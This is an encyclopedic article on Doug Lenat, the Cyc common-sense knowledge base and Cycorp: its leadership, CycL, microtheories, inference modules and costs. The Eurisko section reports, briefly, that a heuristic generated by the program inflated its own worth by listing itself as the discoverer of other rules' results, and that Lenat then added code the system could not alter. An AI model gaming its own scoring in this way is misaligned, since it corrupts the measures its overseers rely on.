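# Doug Lenat and the leadership of Cyc and Cycorp since 1984

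## Who has led Cyc, from 1984 to the years after Lenat

Cyc (the name comes from "encyclopedia") is a computer system for reasoning with common-sense knowledge, which is what nearly everyone knows and so rarely states, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Its builders write this knowledge by hand in formal logic, as facts and general rules called assertions. The assertions make up the knowledge base, and separate software, the inference engine, derives conclusions from them. The American computer scientist Doug Lenat began the project in Austin, Texas, in 1984 and led it until his death on 31 August 2023, first at the research consortium MCC and then at his own company, Cycorp. Cycorp is still in business, but it is much less clear who runs it now.

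Cyc belongs to symbolic AI, the branch of AI that works with explicit statements and rules written in a formal language rather than patterns learned statistically from data. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur who knew Lenat, remarks in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that Aristotle and Leibniz would have found the concept familiar.

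In the early 1980s, symbolic AI was best known commercially for expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from specialists in one narrow field. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) opens with Lenat's favourite story about their weakness, in which a program for skin diseases diagnosed his Chevy with measles. Lenat had answered its questions about spots by describing the car's rust. The program's rules may have worked well for patients, but no dermatologist would think to write down that cars don't catch measles, so it had no rule to prevent the diagnosis.

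### AM and Eurisko

Before he began writing down common sense for Cyc, Lenat worked on programs that make discoveries. AM (short for Automated Mathematician), the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next and what to count as interesting. The program kept a list of possible tasks ranked by numerical priority and applied the relevant heuristics to the top task. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. By applying it to the divisors of numbers, AM picked out the numbers with very few divisors and so arrived at the primes. From there it reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known all this for centuries, but AM had started without the concept of a prime.

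The discoveries then stopped. Lenat and John Seely Brown, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gave an explanation in a 1984 paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by changing old ones slightly. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often gave another meaningful mathematical idea, but as the definitions grew longer, most changes gave nonsense. The heuristics also suited sets better than numbers, and AM could not write new ones. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, two British computer scientists, were harsher, arguing the same year that Lenat's published account did not fully match how the program worked, which made it difficult to tell how much of the discovering AM had done.

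Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to get past the fixed heuristics. He began it at Carnegie Mellon University in 1976 and took it with him when he returned to Stanford two years later. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could alter existing heuristics and produce new ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable result. By Lenat's account, the program produced nothing good for five years. It progressed only after he changed the representation and broke each rule into many small parts, so that a small alteration had a fair chance of making sense.

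Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion-dollar budget on a fleet of warships. Lenat used the program to prepare for a 1981 tournament. According to the obituary at Dignity Memorial, Eurisko ran through the night and produced ideas, some of them ridiculous (one was to change the rules of the game), and each morning Lenat steered it back towards the practical ones. The resulting fleet of small ships barely moved and had little protection but carried enormous firepower, and it beat several hundred other players. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat and Eurisko won again the next year with a new approach. Lenat gave himself roughly 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and the program 40 per cent.

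In his 1983 paper on Eurisko, Lenat described a heuristic, generated by the program, that rose to nearly the highest worth on the scale. At first he could not see why. He traced its operation and found that whenever Eurisko recorded a valuable new conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for other rules' work. An ordinary safeguard would not have worked, because Eurisko's rules had access to the program's own code, including any safeguard. Lenat therefore added a small body of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

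Like AM, Eurisko eventually ran out of discoveries, though it took longer. For every new subject, Lenat had to enter another body of knowledge by hand, and the program made discoveries only until it exhausted that knowledge. It also could not tell a silly idea from a promising one, so Lenat had to step in every morning while it designed the tournament fleet. According to Wolfram, Lenat had at first thought that the main problem in AI was how to search for correct inferences. He now decided that the problem was a lack of knowledge to reason from. He and Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, later argued more generally that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a machine that knows very little can learn very little. In their view, people had to write a broad base of knowledge first. Lenat hoped eventually to connect a discovery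 program like Eurisko to the finished base.

### MCC, 1984 to 1994

A professor with a few graduate students could not write a knowledge base of that size, but the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) could pay for a larger team. Lenat described MCC's origins in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers. American companies feared that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme in advanced computing, would do to their computer industry what Japanese firms had already done in cars and consumer electronics. Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which eased the antitrust risk for competitors who did research together. About 20 large companies then contributed $2 million to $3 million a year each, giving MCC $40 million to $50 million a year for all its projects, including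 Cyc.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency and deputy director of the CIA, headed MCC. He went to see Lenat at Stanford because he was looking for principal scientists. Lenat had been saying loudly that expert systems would not scale up. One of his complaints was that each new system started from nothing, because nobody had written down the millions of rules that all people share. He thought that if somebody did that once, the cost of building the next expert system might fall to a tenth or even a hundredth.

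Work on Cyc started in July 1984, with Lenat as its founder and head. At the museum's meeting, Lenat was emphatic that MCC's member companies funded the work and the intelligence agencies did not, despite Inman's career in intelligence. He said MCC took some government contracts only in its last few years. By the time Cyc left MCC, Apple and Microsoft had joined as members and were supporting the project. Cycorp says $100 million was spent on Cyc in its first decade.

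In those years Lenat directed the work with Ramanathan V. Guha, who joined in 1987 and stayed until 1994. Guha designed much of CycL, the formal logical language in which Cyc's assertions are written. He and Lenat also wrote the 1990 book *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*, the first full account of the system. Guha's Stanford doctorate was on context, or how a machine should handle statements that are true in one setting but not in another. He later became a Google Fellow. Recalling the project for Stanford Magazine, he said that outsiders had thought it "incredibly courageous, gutsy".

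Mary Shepherd also worked on Cyc during the MCC period. She, Lenat, Guha, Karen Pittman and Dexter Pratt wrote the overview of Cyc that appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 1990. She later moved into management at Cycorp. The French-language financial site Zonebourse lists her as the company's senior vice president for operations but gives no dates.

### Cycorp under Lenat

By the middle of the 1990s, Japan's Fifth Generation project was failing, and MCC's members had lost their reason for pooling money. Lenat said they had become more afraid of mutual fund managers than of the Japanese. MCC's more successful projects, including Cyc, left to become companies. Cycorp separated from MCC at the end of 1994 and began work under its own name in January 1995, with Lenat as chief executive. It stayed in Austin because the staff had grown fond of the city.

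MCC kept a share in the new company until shortly before the consortium collapsed, when a Cycorp employee bought that share and became roughly the second-largest shareholder. "I still have most of the stock," Lenat told the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018. He had founded the project, ran the company and owned most of it, so his death would leave open who controlled Cycorp as well as who managed it.

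After the spin-out, research contracts from US government agencies became Cyc's main source of funding for roughly twelve years. From about 2007, commercial work largely replaced them, much of it in finance, energy and health care. Stanford Magazine names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that turned to Cyc.

Michael Witbrock, a New Zealander with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, was Cycorp's vice president of research for part of this period. He came to Cycorp from the internet company Terra Lycos, and by 2003 he was publishing work on faster ways to add knowledge to Cyc, for example through a dialogue between the software and the person entering it. In 2016 he left for IBM, where he led a group working on machine reasoning. He later moved to the University of Auckland.

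For a short time a sister company, Lucid, publicly represented the technology and sold applications of Cyc. Its chief executive was Michael Stewart, a longtime collaborator of Lenat's. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, and with banks to look for insider trading. Lenat said the technology was coming to market after three decades because of "the doneness of Cyc", and that what remained to be added was mostly knowledge specific to fields such as finance or oncology. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who later co-wrote Lenat's last paper, was curious but noncommittal, and noted that hardly anything had been said about Cyc in public for a decade.

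Lucid displaced Cycorp only briefly. *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer* (Lenat, 2018), a webinar for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, listed Lenat as Cycorp's founder and chief executive. The biography in the slides does not mention anyone sharing the post.

### Since August 2023

Cycorp does not appear to have announced a successor to Lenat, and no press report seems to have named one. As late as July 2026, the only entry under the leadership team heading on Cycorp's leadership page was a memorial to him. Apart from the memorial heading, the text is an old biography that still describes Lenat as chief executive and says he runs four conferences a year, so it is more likely that nobody has updated the page than that the company has no managers.

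Stephen Garrison is the best candidate for leader of Cycorp after Lenat. In June 2026 Zonebourse still listed him as "President & Co-CEO", without a start date. He had earlier been a special assistant for domestic policy in George W. Bush's White House, a principal at the consultancy Bain and Company, and chief executive of a hospital that he helped to turn around. Immediately before Cycorp he ran Cooper Wellness Strategies, the corporate and technology affiliate of the Cooper Clinic.

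The entry does not name the other co-chief executive, who may well have been Lenat. The University of Pittsburgh's *Hall of Fame*, also undated, describes Lenat as both president and chief executive, which would fit if he later made Garrison president and shared the role of chief executive. If so, the arrangement probably began after the February 2018 webinar and ended with Lenat's death, and the directory has kept Garrison's old title. But this is inference. Another person could have become co-chief executive since, or Garrison could have left.

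Business directories don't settle who has led Cycorp since Lenat's death, because they can be slow to update. In July 2024, more than ten months after he died, Zonebourse still listed him among Garrison's active colleagues at Cycorp, together with Shepherd, Jon Curtis and Mark Zucker. Owler still named Lenat as chief executive in June 2025. The only other senior officer on record is the chief financial officer, Heath Hindman, but his profile on The Org is undated and may also be out of date. It describes him as an accountant who had previously worked at Ernst & Young and at several technology and consulting firms.

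Garrison is therefore the person most likely to be running Cycorp, though the evidence is a single undated listing. Neither the date of his appointment nor the name of the person who shared the title with him is public. Cycorp, a private company, does not seem to have disclosed what happened to Lenat's majority holding.

Cycorp has continued to operate. In September 2026 it described itself as the world's leading provider of "Machine Reasoning AI", with a team of computer scientists, logicians and language specialists in Austin. It sells to businesses, and one of its products, *hospital advisor*, is software for planning discharges, staffing and patient flow, an area close to Garrison's background. Cycorp is small by the standards of the AI industry. Owler estimates that it has 25 to 100 employees and annual revenue of no more than $5 million, but Owler is a poor source for a private company's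 finances, since its directory had not recorded the chief executive's death.

Researchers outside the company also describe Cyc as active. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write that the initiative "continues to this day". The paper's more than 30 signatories, including Witbrock, want a new public store of knowledge that is built in the open. They think Cyc cannot fill that role because Cycorp's intellectual property restrictions deny other researchers access to most of the knowledge base.

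## How Cyc represents knowledge and reasons with it

### CycL

A question, like the assertions in the knowledge base, has to be in CycL before the inference engine can work on it. The project started with a simpler language of frames and slots. A frame is a record for one thing, and each slot holds one property, so the frame for Fred might have a slot labelled "wife" that contains "Wilma". Knowledge graphs, which many companies now use to store facts as links between pairs of things, have much the same structure. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a white paper for potential customers, likens knowledge graphs to a language of three-word sentences.

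Many ordinary statements don't fit that form. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples that the first language handled badly. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things instead of two. A sentence about what Israel believes the United States wanted has one statement nested inside another. A remark that an expert entered most of the meningitis rules in 1975 is about other assertions, and a frame has no natural place for it.

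General statements need more than slots as well. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare two sentences with the same grammar, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". People know that all Swedes share a king but not a mother. In logic, the difference shows up in the order of the symbols:

- King: ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → kingOf(x, y))
- Mother: ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x motherOf(x, y))

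"∃x" means "there is an x", "∀y" means "for every y", and the arrow means "if … then". In the first formula, "∃x" comes before "∀y", so the king x must be the same for every Swede y. In the second, "∃x" comes after "∀y", so each Swede y can have a different mother x.

These formulas need only first-order logic, in which variables stand for things. Higher-order logic also has variables for relations and, in Cyc's version, for whole statements, so a rule can deal with someone's beliefs or with other rules. In *Douglas Lenat*, a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat said the team was led "kicking and screaming" from one logic to the next. According to his later account, CycL was a higher-order language by the late 1980s, but his 1995 article describes it only as first-order logic with some second-order extensions.

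A short CycL expression looks like this:

`(genls Dog PartiallyTangible)`

The relation comes first and the things it relates follow, all inside one pair of parentheses. `Dog` stands for the collection of all dogs, and `PartiallyTangible` for everything that has at least some physical substance. `genls` (from "generalisation") means that every member of the first collection also belongs to the second. So dogs are at least partly tangible. A slightly longer example gives the number of a dog's legs:

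`(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)`

The long first word means "for all of these, there exist this many of those", so the whole expression means that every dog has four legs as anatomical parts. CycL also has functions, which make new terms from existing ones. For example, `(LiquidFn Nitrogen)` denotes liquid nitrogen, so nobody has to define liquid nitrogen separately.

Cycorp claims that CycL can express anything that English can. Even if its grammar allows this, somebody still has to supply the concepts, and English words are often too vague to use as concepts. Coffee in a cup, sugar in coffee, air in a room and a person in a jacket are different relations. If you turn the cup upside down, the coffee falls out, but the sugar stays in the coffee. Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Cyc had about 75 kinds of "in" and perhaps 50 or 60 kinds of love. Such distinctions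 help explain why the ontology, Cyc's organised vocabulary of concepts and relations, had grown to about 1.5 million general concepts by 2021.

### Contexts and exceptions

In the early years, the team tried to write assertions that held in any context, and it put them all into one large pool. But in classical logic, one contradiction makes everything provable. Suppose the pool contains both "Elvis is dead" and "Elvis is not dead". From the first, the system can derive "Elvis is dead or the moon is made of cheese". The second rules out "Elvis is dead", so the moon must be made of cheese. People's beliefs about the world contain many small inconsistencies, and Lenat said his team took about five years to accept that a knowledge base of this size could not be consistent as a whole.

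Cyc groups its assertions into microtheories, which are named contexts within which those assertions hold. If a user asks Cyc to name some Jedi, it can list several in the Star Wars context, but in the real-world context it answers that there are none. The two answers don't conflict, because only assertions within the same microtheory have to agree. Experts who disagree can each have a microtheory, and Cyc can then report what each expert would advise and why.

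Microtheories inherit from more general ones. What holds in Texas generally holds in Austin, so Cycorp's ontologists, who write the assertions, can enter it once for Texas. A microtheory can have several parents. The one for Canadian professional hockey inherits from Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period after 1900 and the real world. Lenat and Marcus put the number of named microtheories at about 10,000, and CycL has functions that combine existing ones when a question requires several.

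Assertions in the same context can leave their common assumptions unstated. "Fluorine is a gas" is true at the temperatures and pressures normal on the Earth's surface, and a microtheory about normal physical conditions states those conditions once for everything in it. Moving an assertion into another context is harder, because its assumptions have to move with it. Lenat gave the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The assertion about noses assumes adequate light, so it doesn't contradict the fact that you can't see anything in a context of total darkness. Anyone importing the assertion into that context has to import the assumption about light too.

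Even within one context, most assertions are only default-true, meaning that Cyc treats them as true unless it has an exception. Dogs have four legs, but a particular dog may have three. Exceptions can also apply to a whole type and have exceptions of their own. Teachers usually have sedentary jobs, gym teachers don't, and a gym teacher recovering from an injury may be sedentary. A small number of assertions, such as the rules of arithmetic, have no exceptions. Lenat and Marcus point out that even "every person has an older mother" must have exceptions, because otherwise there would already have been infinitely many people.

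Cyc originally gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, as many expert systems did. But nobody knew the true probabilities, so the numbers were largely made up. According to Lenat, people building expert systems would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another, which was unmanageable with dozens of people writing hundreds of thousands of rules. The Cyc team dropped the numbers except where real statistics existed. An ontologist can still add an assertion that one rule is less likely to hold than another.

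### The first step

Lenat and Marcus work through a small example of how Cyc reasons. Almost anyone would say that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The description doesn't mention smiling, so Cyc needs other assertions to connect the event to a smile.

The situation first has to go into logic. Call the person p, the daughter d and the event e. Then p is a person, d is p's daughter, e is an event in which d walks, and p sees e. To capture the word "first", the description adds that there is no earlier event in which d walked. Six common-sense rules are also available:

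1. People love their children.
2. Finding out that someone you love has achieved something significant makes you happy.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. For a person, taking a first step is a significant achievement.
5. If you see an event, you know who is doing what.
6. A person's daughter is one of that person's children.

In logical notation the first rule is (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), where "∧" means "and". In words, any person x who has a child y loves that child.

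Cyc assumes the opposite of the expected answer and looks for a contradiction. It adds the negated question, "p is not smiling during e", to the situation and the rules, and starts combining statements. Rules 6 and 1 give "people love their daughters", and together with the situation this gives "p loves d". Lenat and Marcus spell out only these first steps, but the rest can go as follows. By rule 5, p knows that d is walking. There was no earlier walk, so this is d's first step and, by rule 4, a significant achievement. Since p loves d and has found out about the achievement, rule 2 makes p happy, and by rule 3 p is smiling. That contradicts the negated question. Cyc treats the situation and the rules as given, so it rejects the negated question and answers yes.

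Even this version has gaps. Rule 4 applies to people, but neither the situation nor the rules specify that a person's daughter is a person, or that p smiles while watching and not a week later. A complete derivation would need several more rules of this kind, which are too obvious for anyone to mention.

A user can also read the chain backwards as an explanation. p is smiling because p is happy, and p is happy because p has just seen someone p loves achieve something significant. p loves her because she is p's daughter, daughters are children, and people love their children. Cyc uses templates to turn each CycL step into somewhat stilted English, and it records where every assertion came from.

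Lenat had a personal reason to care about explanations. When his daughter was a baby, around 1980, doctors diagnosed meningitis but couldn't meaningfully explain why to her parents. Ted Shortliffe, a colleague at Stanford, entered her case into Mycin, his expert system for blood infections. Mycin gave the same diagnosis and recommended the same treatment, but also listed the reasons step by step, which Lenat said "made all the difference in the world".

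### Arguments for and against

The logic in the first-step example is valid, but its premises are only usually true. Some parents don't love their children, and happy people don't always smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result an argument rather than a proof.

Uncertainty can compound along a chain of default rules. As an invented example, suppose that each of six rules holds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. For a hundred steps at 99% each, it is about 37%. Cycorp says that Cyc typically produces chains of hundreds or even thousands of steps in its applications. For a thousand-step chain to hold 90% of the time, each step would have to hold about 99.99% of the time.

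Cyc's actual chains are probably more reliable than this arithmetic suggests. Many steps, such as the one from daughter to child, have almost no exceptions, and a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails. But without numerical certainties, Cyc can't directly calculate how uncertain a conclusion is after many steps.

Instead, Cyc gathers the arguments it can find for and against each possible answer, then applies further rules to rank them. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, a city in the Basque Country. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too. Another rule in the example supports Basque, because it says that most residents of Vitoria mainly speak it. Few people in the world speak Basque, which is a weak argument against it. Cyc ranks specific arguments above general ones. The rule about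 Vitoria is the most specific, so Cyc concludes that Fred mainly speaks Basque at home.

Most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so the conclusion would probably be wrong. The example shows how ranking settles a conflict between two rules, but also that ranking can't correct a false rule. Here the false rule wins because it is more specific.

Lenat and Marcus mention other preferences people use, such as favoring recent arguments over stale ones and short arguments over long ones. Favoring short arguments would help limit the build-up of doubt, though they don't explain how far Cyc relies on this preference. If strong arguments remain on both sides and no rule can rank them, Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

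### Speed and completeness

All of this depends on finding the relevant arguments in a reasonable time. A reasoner is complete if it can find every conclusion that follows from its premises. First-order logic has a complete method. A program can work through the possible proofs one after another, and it will eventually reach a proof if one exists. If there is no proof, however, the program may search forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows. Full higher-order logic, on its standard interpretation, has no complete method.

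The size of the knowledge base makes the search even harder. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions in one step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions in a few more. Hardly any of them would be relevant to a given question. A general theorem prover tries to derive the answer from the assertions by logic alone, and it has no quick way to find the relevant ones.

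Designers of symbolic systems have to trade expressiveness against complete and efficient inference, and most have chosen a less expressive language. With a knowledge graph, a system can quickly infer "Fido is a mammal" from "Fido is a dog" and "dogs are mammals", but it can't easily represent what Juliet thought Romeo would believe. The Cyc team kept the expressive language. Lenat wrote in 1995 that they "eventually gave up completeness of inference" in return for expressiveness and efficiency. Cycorp is less candid in its white paper. Despite Cyc's incomplete inference, the company promises that whenever a person would draw a conclusion from English statements, Cyc will draw the same conclusion from their CycL translations.

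To recover some speed, the team separated the question of what Cyc should know from how it could reason efficiently. People write assertions in ordinary CycL, at what the team calls the epistemological level. At the heuristic level, Cyc also keeps copies of this knowledge in forms suited to particular kinds of problem. Heuristic-level modules, which each specialise in one kind of sub-problem, reason with these copies much faster than general theorem proving could. Cyc had 20 such modules in 1989. *Cyc Architecture and API*, an older technical document, mentions hundreds, and by 2021 there were more than 1,100.

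One widely useful module handles transitive relations, such as location. If Austin is in Texas and Texas is in the United States, then Austin is in the United States. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links. The module stores the results in advance and looks up the answer in one step. This takes extra storage. For example, about a dozen links lie between `Dog` and `PartiallyTangible`, and a chain of 12 links connects 13 concepts, so the module has to store 78 pairs instead of 12. Lenat thought this well worthwhile for questions that come up often, because storage is cheap.

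Other modules are much narrower. One recognises quadratic equations and applies the standard formula, and another balances chemical equations. New modules often come from applications in which Cyc gets the right answer too slowly. The team shows Cyc's reasoning to an expert and asks how people avoid all those steps. Some experts say they "just know", but others describe a special notation or shortcut that the programmers can turn into a module.

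The inference engine in effect sends each question to all the modules. The most efficient one that can make progress works on it for a while and may send smaller problems back to the others, and the process repeats. Each application has a time limit, which is short if a person is waiting for a reply in conversation. The engine interrupts a module that exceeds its own time estimate and skips those that would take too long. If the application's time limit is reached, Cyc suspends work on the question.

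Cyc also has rules about how to search. One might be to try disproving a statement after failing for a long time to prove it. Another is that needing integration by parts, a calculus technique, twice in the same problem is fine, but needing it a third time probably means the search is taking the wrong approach. Cycorp estimates that Cyc spends about 90% of its time running modules, 9% reconsidering its tactics and 1% reconsidering its overall strategy.

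Programmers can save further time by turning a common pattern of rules into a single new relation. `relationAllExistsCount`, from the dog example, puts a general rule about all dogs into one simple expression. Lenat had started Cyc because he thought that AI lacked knowledge more than it lacked clever search, but he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that inference had taken 40 to 50 per cent of the project's effort. The inference engine's code and the full list of modules are proprietary, so the evidence for how well the modules work together comes mainly from Lenat and Cycorp.

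For many years the general theorem prover remained available as a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat disclosed that the team had "quietly" switched it off about a decade earlier. They had noticed that more than a million queries in a row had timed out after reaching the prover, and that this had been happening for decades. The only effect, he wrote, was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. In the 2021 interview, he had still counted the prover among Cyc's modules and said only that it was so slow that "you never want to call on it".

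If Cyc finds no argument for a statement, the statement may still be true. The knowledge base may lack the necessary assertions, or the statement may follow from them through reasoning that no module covers or that takes longer than the time limit allows. A longer search might find the missing proof if Cyc had a working theorem prover, but without one, extra time may not help at all.

An incomplete search can also lead Cyc to a wrong answer, because Cyc keeps a default conclusion until it finds an exception or a better argument against it. If the search stopped at the general rule about teachers, for instance, Cyc would conclude that a gym teacher has a sedentary job.

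## Building the knowledge by hand: promises, costs and results

### From a sentence to an assertion

An inference engine can only combine what people have put into the knowledge base. Cyc's ontologists couldn't copy common sense out of reference books, so they looked for it in what writers leave out. Lenat and Marcus explain the method with an example: "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" were replaced with "roof", "its" would refer to the barn, although the grammar would be the same. The writer relied on readers to know that horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns don't have heads. The ontologist's first job is to notice this unstated knowledge and write it down.

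The next step is to put each fact into CycL. With the relation from the example about dogs' legs, the first one could look like this:

`(relationAllExistsCount Horse anatomicalPart Head 1)`

This gives every horse one head, but all horses could still share the same one, as all Swedes share a king. The ontologist therefore has to add that no two horses share a head. The ontologist also adds that a horse keeps its head for life, that the head joins the body at the top of the neck, and that it faces forward.

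The ontologist also makes each assertion as general as possible while it is still default-true. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads", with exceptions for animals such as jellyfish. A software tool helps by moving up the ontology step by step. Starting from "different horses don't share a leg", it can replace "horse" with "physical object" and "leg" with "physical part", giving "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Generalising further would be a mistake, since different things often share an owner or a country of origin. Lenat and Marcus consider the rule about physical parts a good generalisation, but it needs an exception they don't mention, because a horse and its leg are different physical objects and the hoof is part of both.

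Another tool searches for existing assertions that seem to contradict the new one. Such a conflict is usually helpful because it often means the two assertions hold in different contexts, such as different years. The ontologist can then put each in the right microtheory. According to Lenat and Marcus, a person checks every assertion for accuracy, generality and context before it enters the knowledge base.

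Good generalisations save a lot of work. For example, Cyc could use a rule that no moose is a mouse to infer that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. Writing such rules for just the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take about 100 million rules, or half that if each pair counts only once. Instead, the team connected Cyc to the Linnaean classification of living things and added a single rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one lies within the other. This works because biological groups form a tree whose branches never rejoin.

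Lenat described a similar rule for professions in 1995. Cyc had about a thousand professions, and one assertion that they are mostly unconnected replaced another million assertions. For this reason he called the exact number of assertions "a red herring". A badly organised knowledge base needs more assertions to express the same knowledge.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Lenat expected hand entry to be a temporary stage. In the first plan, published in 1985, he, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd proposed that a small group begin with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopaedia, one of each type, and the common sense needed to understand them. They illustrated the need for common sense with two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To make the same inference, Cyc would need the information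 that news of famous people's deaths travels widely, especially to their old enemies.

From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would add the other 30,000 or so articles. They would copy a similar entry and change what differed. For example, they could turn the entry for pewter into one for Britannia metal, a related alloy. Expert systems and commercial products would follow later in the 1990s.

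The plan also set out signs of failure. In 1985 a new article typically required dozens of new common-sense concepts, and Lenat and his co-authors expected this to fall to about one new concept for every ten articles. If the 400 types of article were not within reach after a few years, they would rethink the entire project. They also warned that continued failure to make good use of a large entry team could be fatal. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains longer. The 1985 timetable had depended on many people entering knowledge cheaply, and Cycorp didn't find a way to do that.

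Lenat often compared the work to priming a pump. He expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading. His estimate of how much was enough changed. By his 1995 account, the original aim had been a million assertions, after which learning by reading would begin in the mid-1990s. In 1991, *Scientific American* had reported that he expected to reach the break-even point at about ten million facts. The table compares his main forecasts with what happened, including his and Guha's 1990 suggestion that the project might be over in five years.

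| Date | Forecast or claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 types of encyclopaedia article by 1988 and the rest by 1993, followed by products | The team turned to what the articles leave unsaid; there seems to be no public record that it finished the 400 |
| 1990 | The project might conclude in 1995 | Cycorp was still developing the knowledge base in 2023 |
| 1995 | Cyc is close to learning by reading | People still checked every new assertion in 2023 |
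| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all recorded human knowledge by 2011 | About 30 million assertions by 2022 |
| 2016 | "Doneness", apart mainly from specialist knowledge | In 2023 Lenat and Marcus called the knowledge base "often not deep and broad enough" |

Cyc made some progress in reading. In 2006 Cycorp researchers described software that collected candidate facts from text and checked them against the knowledge base. Human reviewers found about half of the resulting sentences correct. The software could help a person checking each sentence work faster, but adding them all without human review would soon fill the knowledge base with errors.

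### Size, effort and cost

Three estimates of the original effort are in circulation. The lowest comes from the 1985 plan, in which Lenat and his co-authors assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day. Most of the 30,000 articles were one paragraph long, so at 200 working days a year, entering them would take 150 person-years. This covered only the entry staff, not the researchers who were to encode the first articles and half of the common sense, and who would work much more slowly.

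The other two estimates, 350 and 1,000 person-years, are conflicting versions of a figure Lenat gave in 1986 for about 250,000 rules. Both appear to come from the same popular book, Time-Life's *Understanding Computers: Artificial Intelligence*, so one is probably a misquotation. The higher version includes a remark that the true figure was probably twice as large. Doubling it gives the eventual total of about 2,000 person-years, so the remark may reflect hindsight.

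Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), the best outside source for the middle of the project, reported 1.5 million assertions for $60 million and 600 person-years of work. The table lists these figures with the totals from other years.

| Date | Assertions | Person-years | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | About 1 million | About 100 | $100 million, according to Cycorp |
| 2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million |
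| 2017 | 24.5 million | About 2,000 | No figure |
| 2022–23 | About 30 million | About 2,000 | $200 million |

These figures don't fit together well. Cyc can't have cost $100 million by 1994 and only $60 million by 2002, unless the two totals cover different things. The total of 2,000 person-years didn't change between 2017 and 2023, although Cycorp kept working. It also equals exactly 50 people working for 40 years, so it is probably a round estimate. The count of assertions rose from about 15 million in 2015 to 24.5 million in 2017, but was only "over 25 million" in 2021. A change in the counting method would explain this better than two years of extraordinary productivity.

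Yuxi Liu, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, collected many of these numbers for a long critical essay in April 2025. Liu estimated that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. But Liu's own totals, $200 million and 30 million assertions, give an average of about $6.70, higher than either estimate. The 2002 figures give $40 per assertion. If the last 15 million assertions cost $0.70 each, they cost about $10 million in total, and the first 15 million cost nearly $13 each. Liu is probably right that the price fell sharply, but $5 looks too low for the earlier period.

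At 2,000 hours a year, the 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc come to 4 million hours, or eight minutes for each of its 30 million assertions. Work on inference took 40 to 50 per cent of the effort, which leaves four or five minutes per assertion. Lenat estimated that writing and testing one rule took about 80 minutes, so most of the assertions must have taken far less work than that, perhaps because they were simple facts or links that staff could enter quickly.

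### What Cyc was used for

After the move to Cycorp, customers' needs shaped much of the work. In 2005 Lenat guessed that maybe half of the company's funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go. Some details of two of the resulting applications are public.

The first is a system that Cycorp began in 2007 for the Cleveland Clinic. It helped medical researchers find groups of heart patients in the clinic's records. A researcher typed a request such as "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve". Cyc suggested fragments of CycL that might match parts of it, the researcher picked the right ones, and Cyc combined them into a query. Cyc avoided the hardest part of understanding English because the researcher made the final choice of meaning.

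Lenat later said that the project had required about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries predated the project. If so, the system made extensive use of Cyc's general knowledge, but that doesn't show that the knowledge was necessary. To find out, Cycorp would have to compare the system with a conventional medical database or run it without the general assertions, and it doesn't seem to have published either test.

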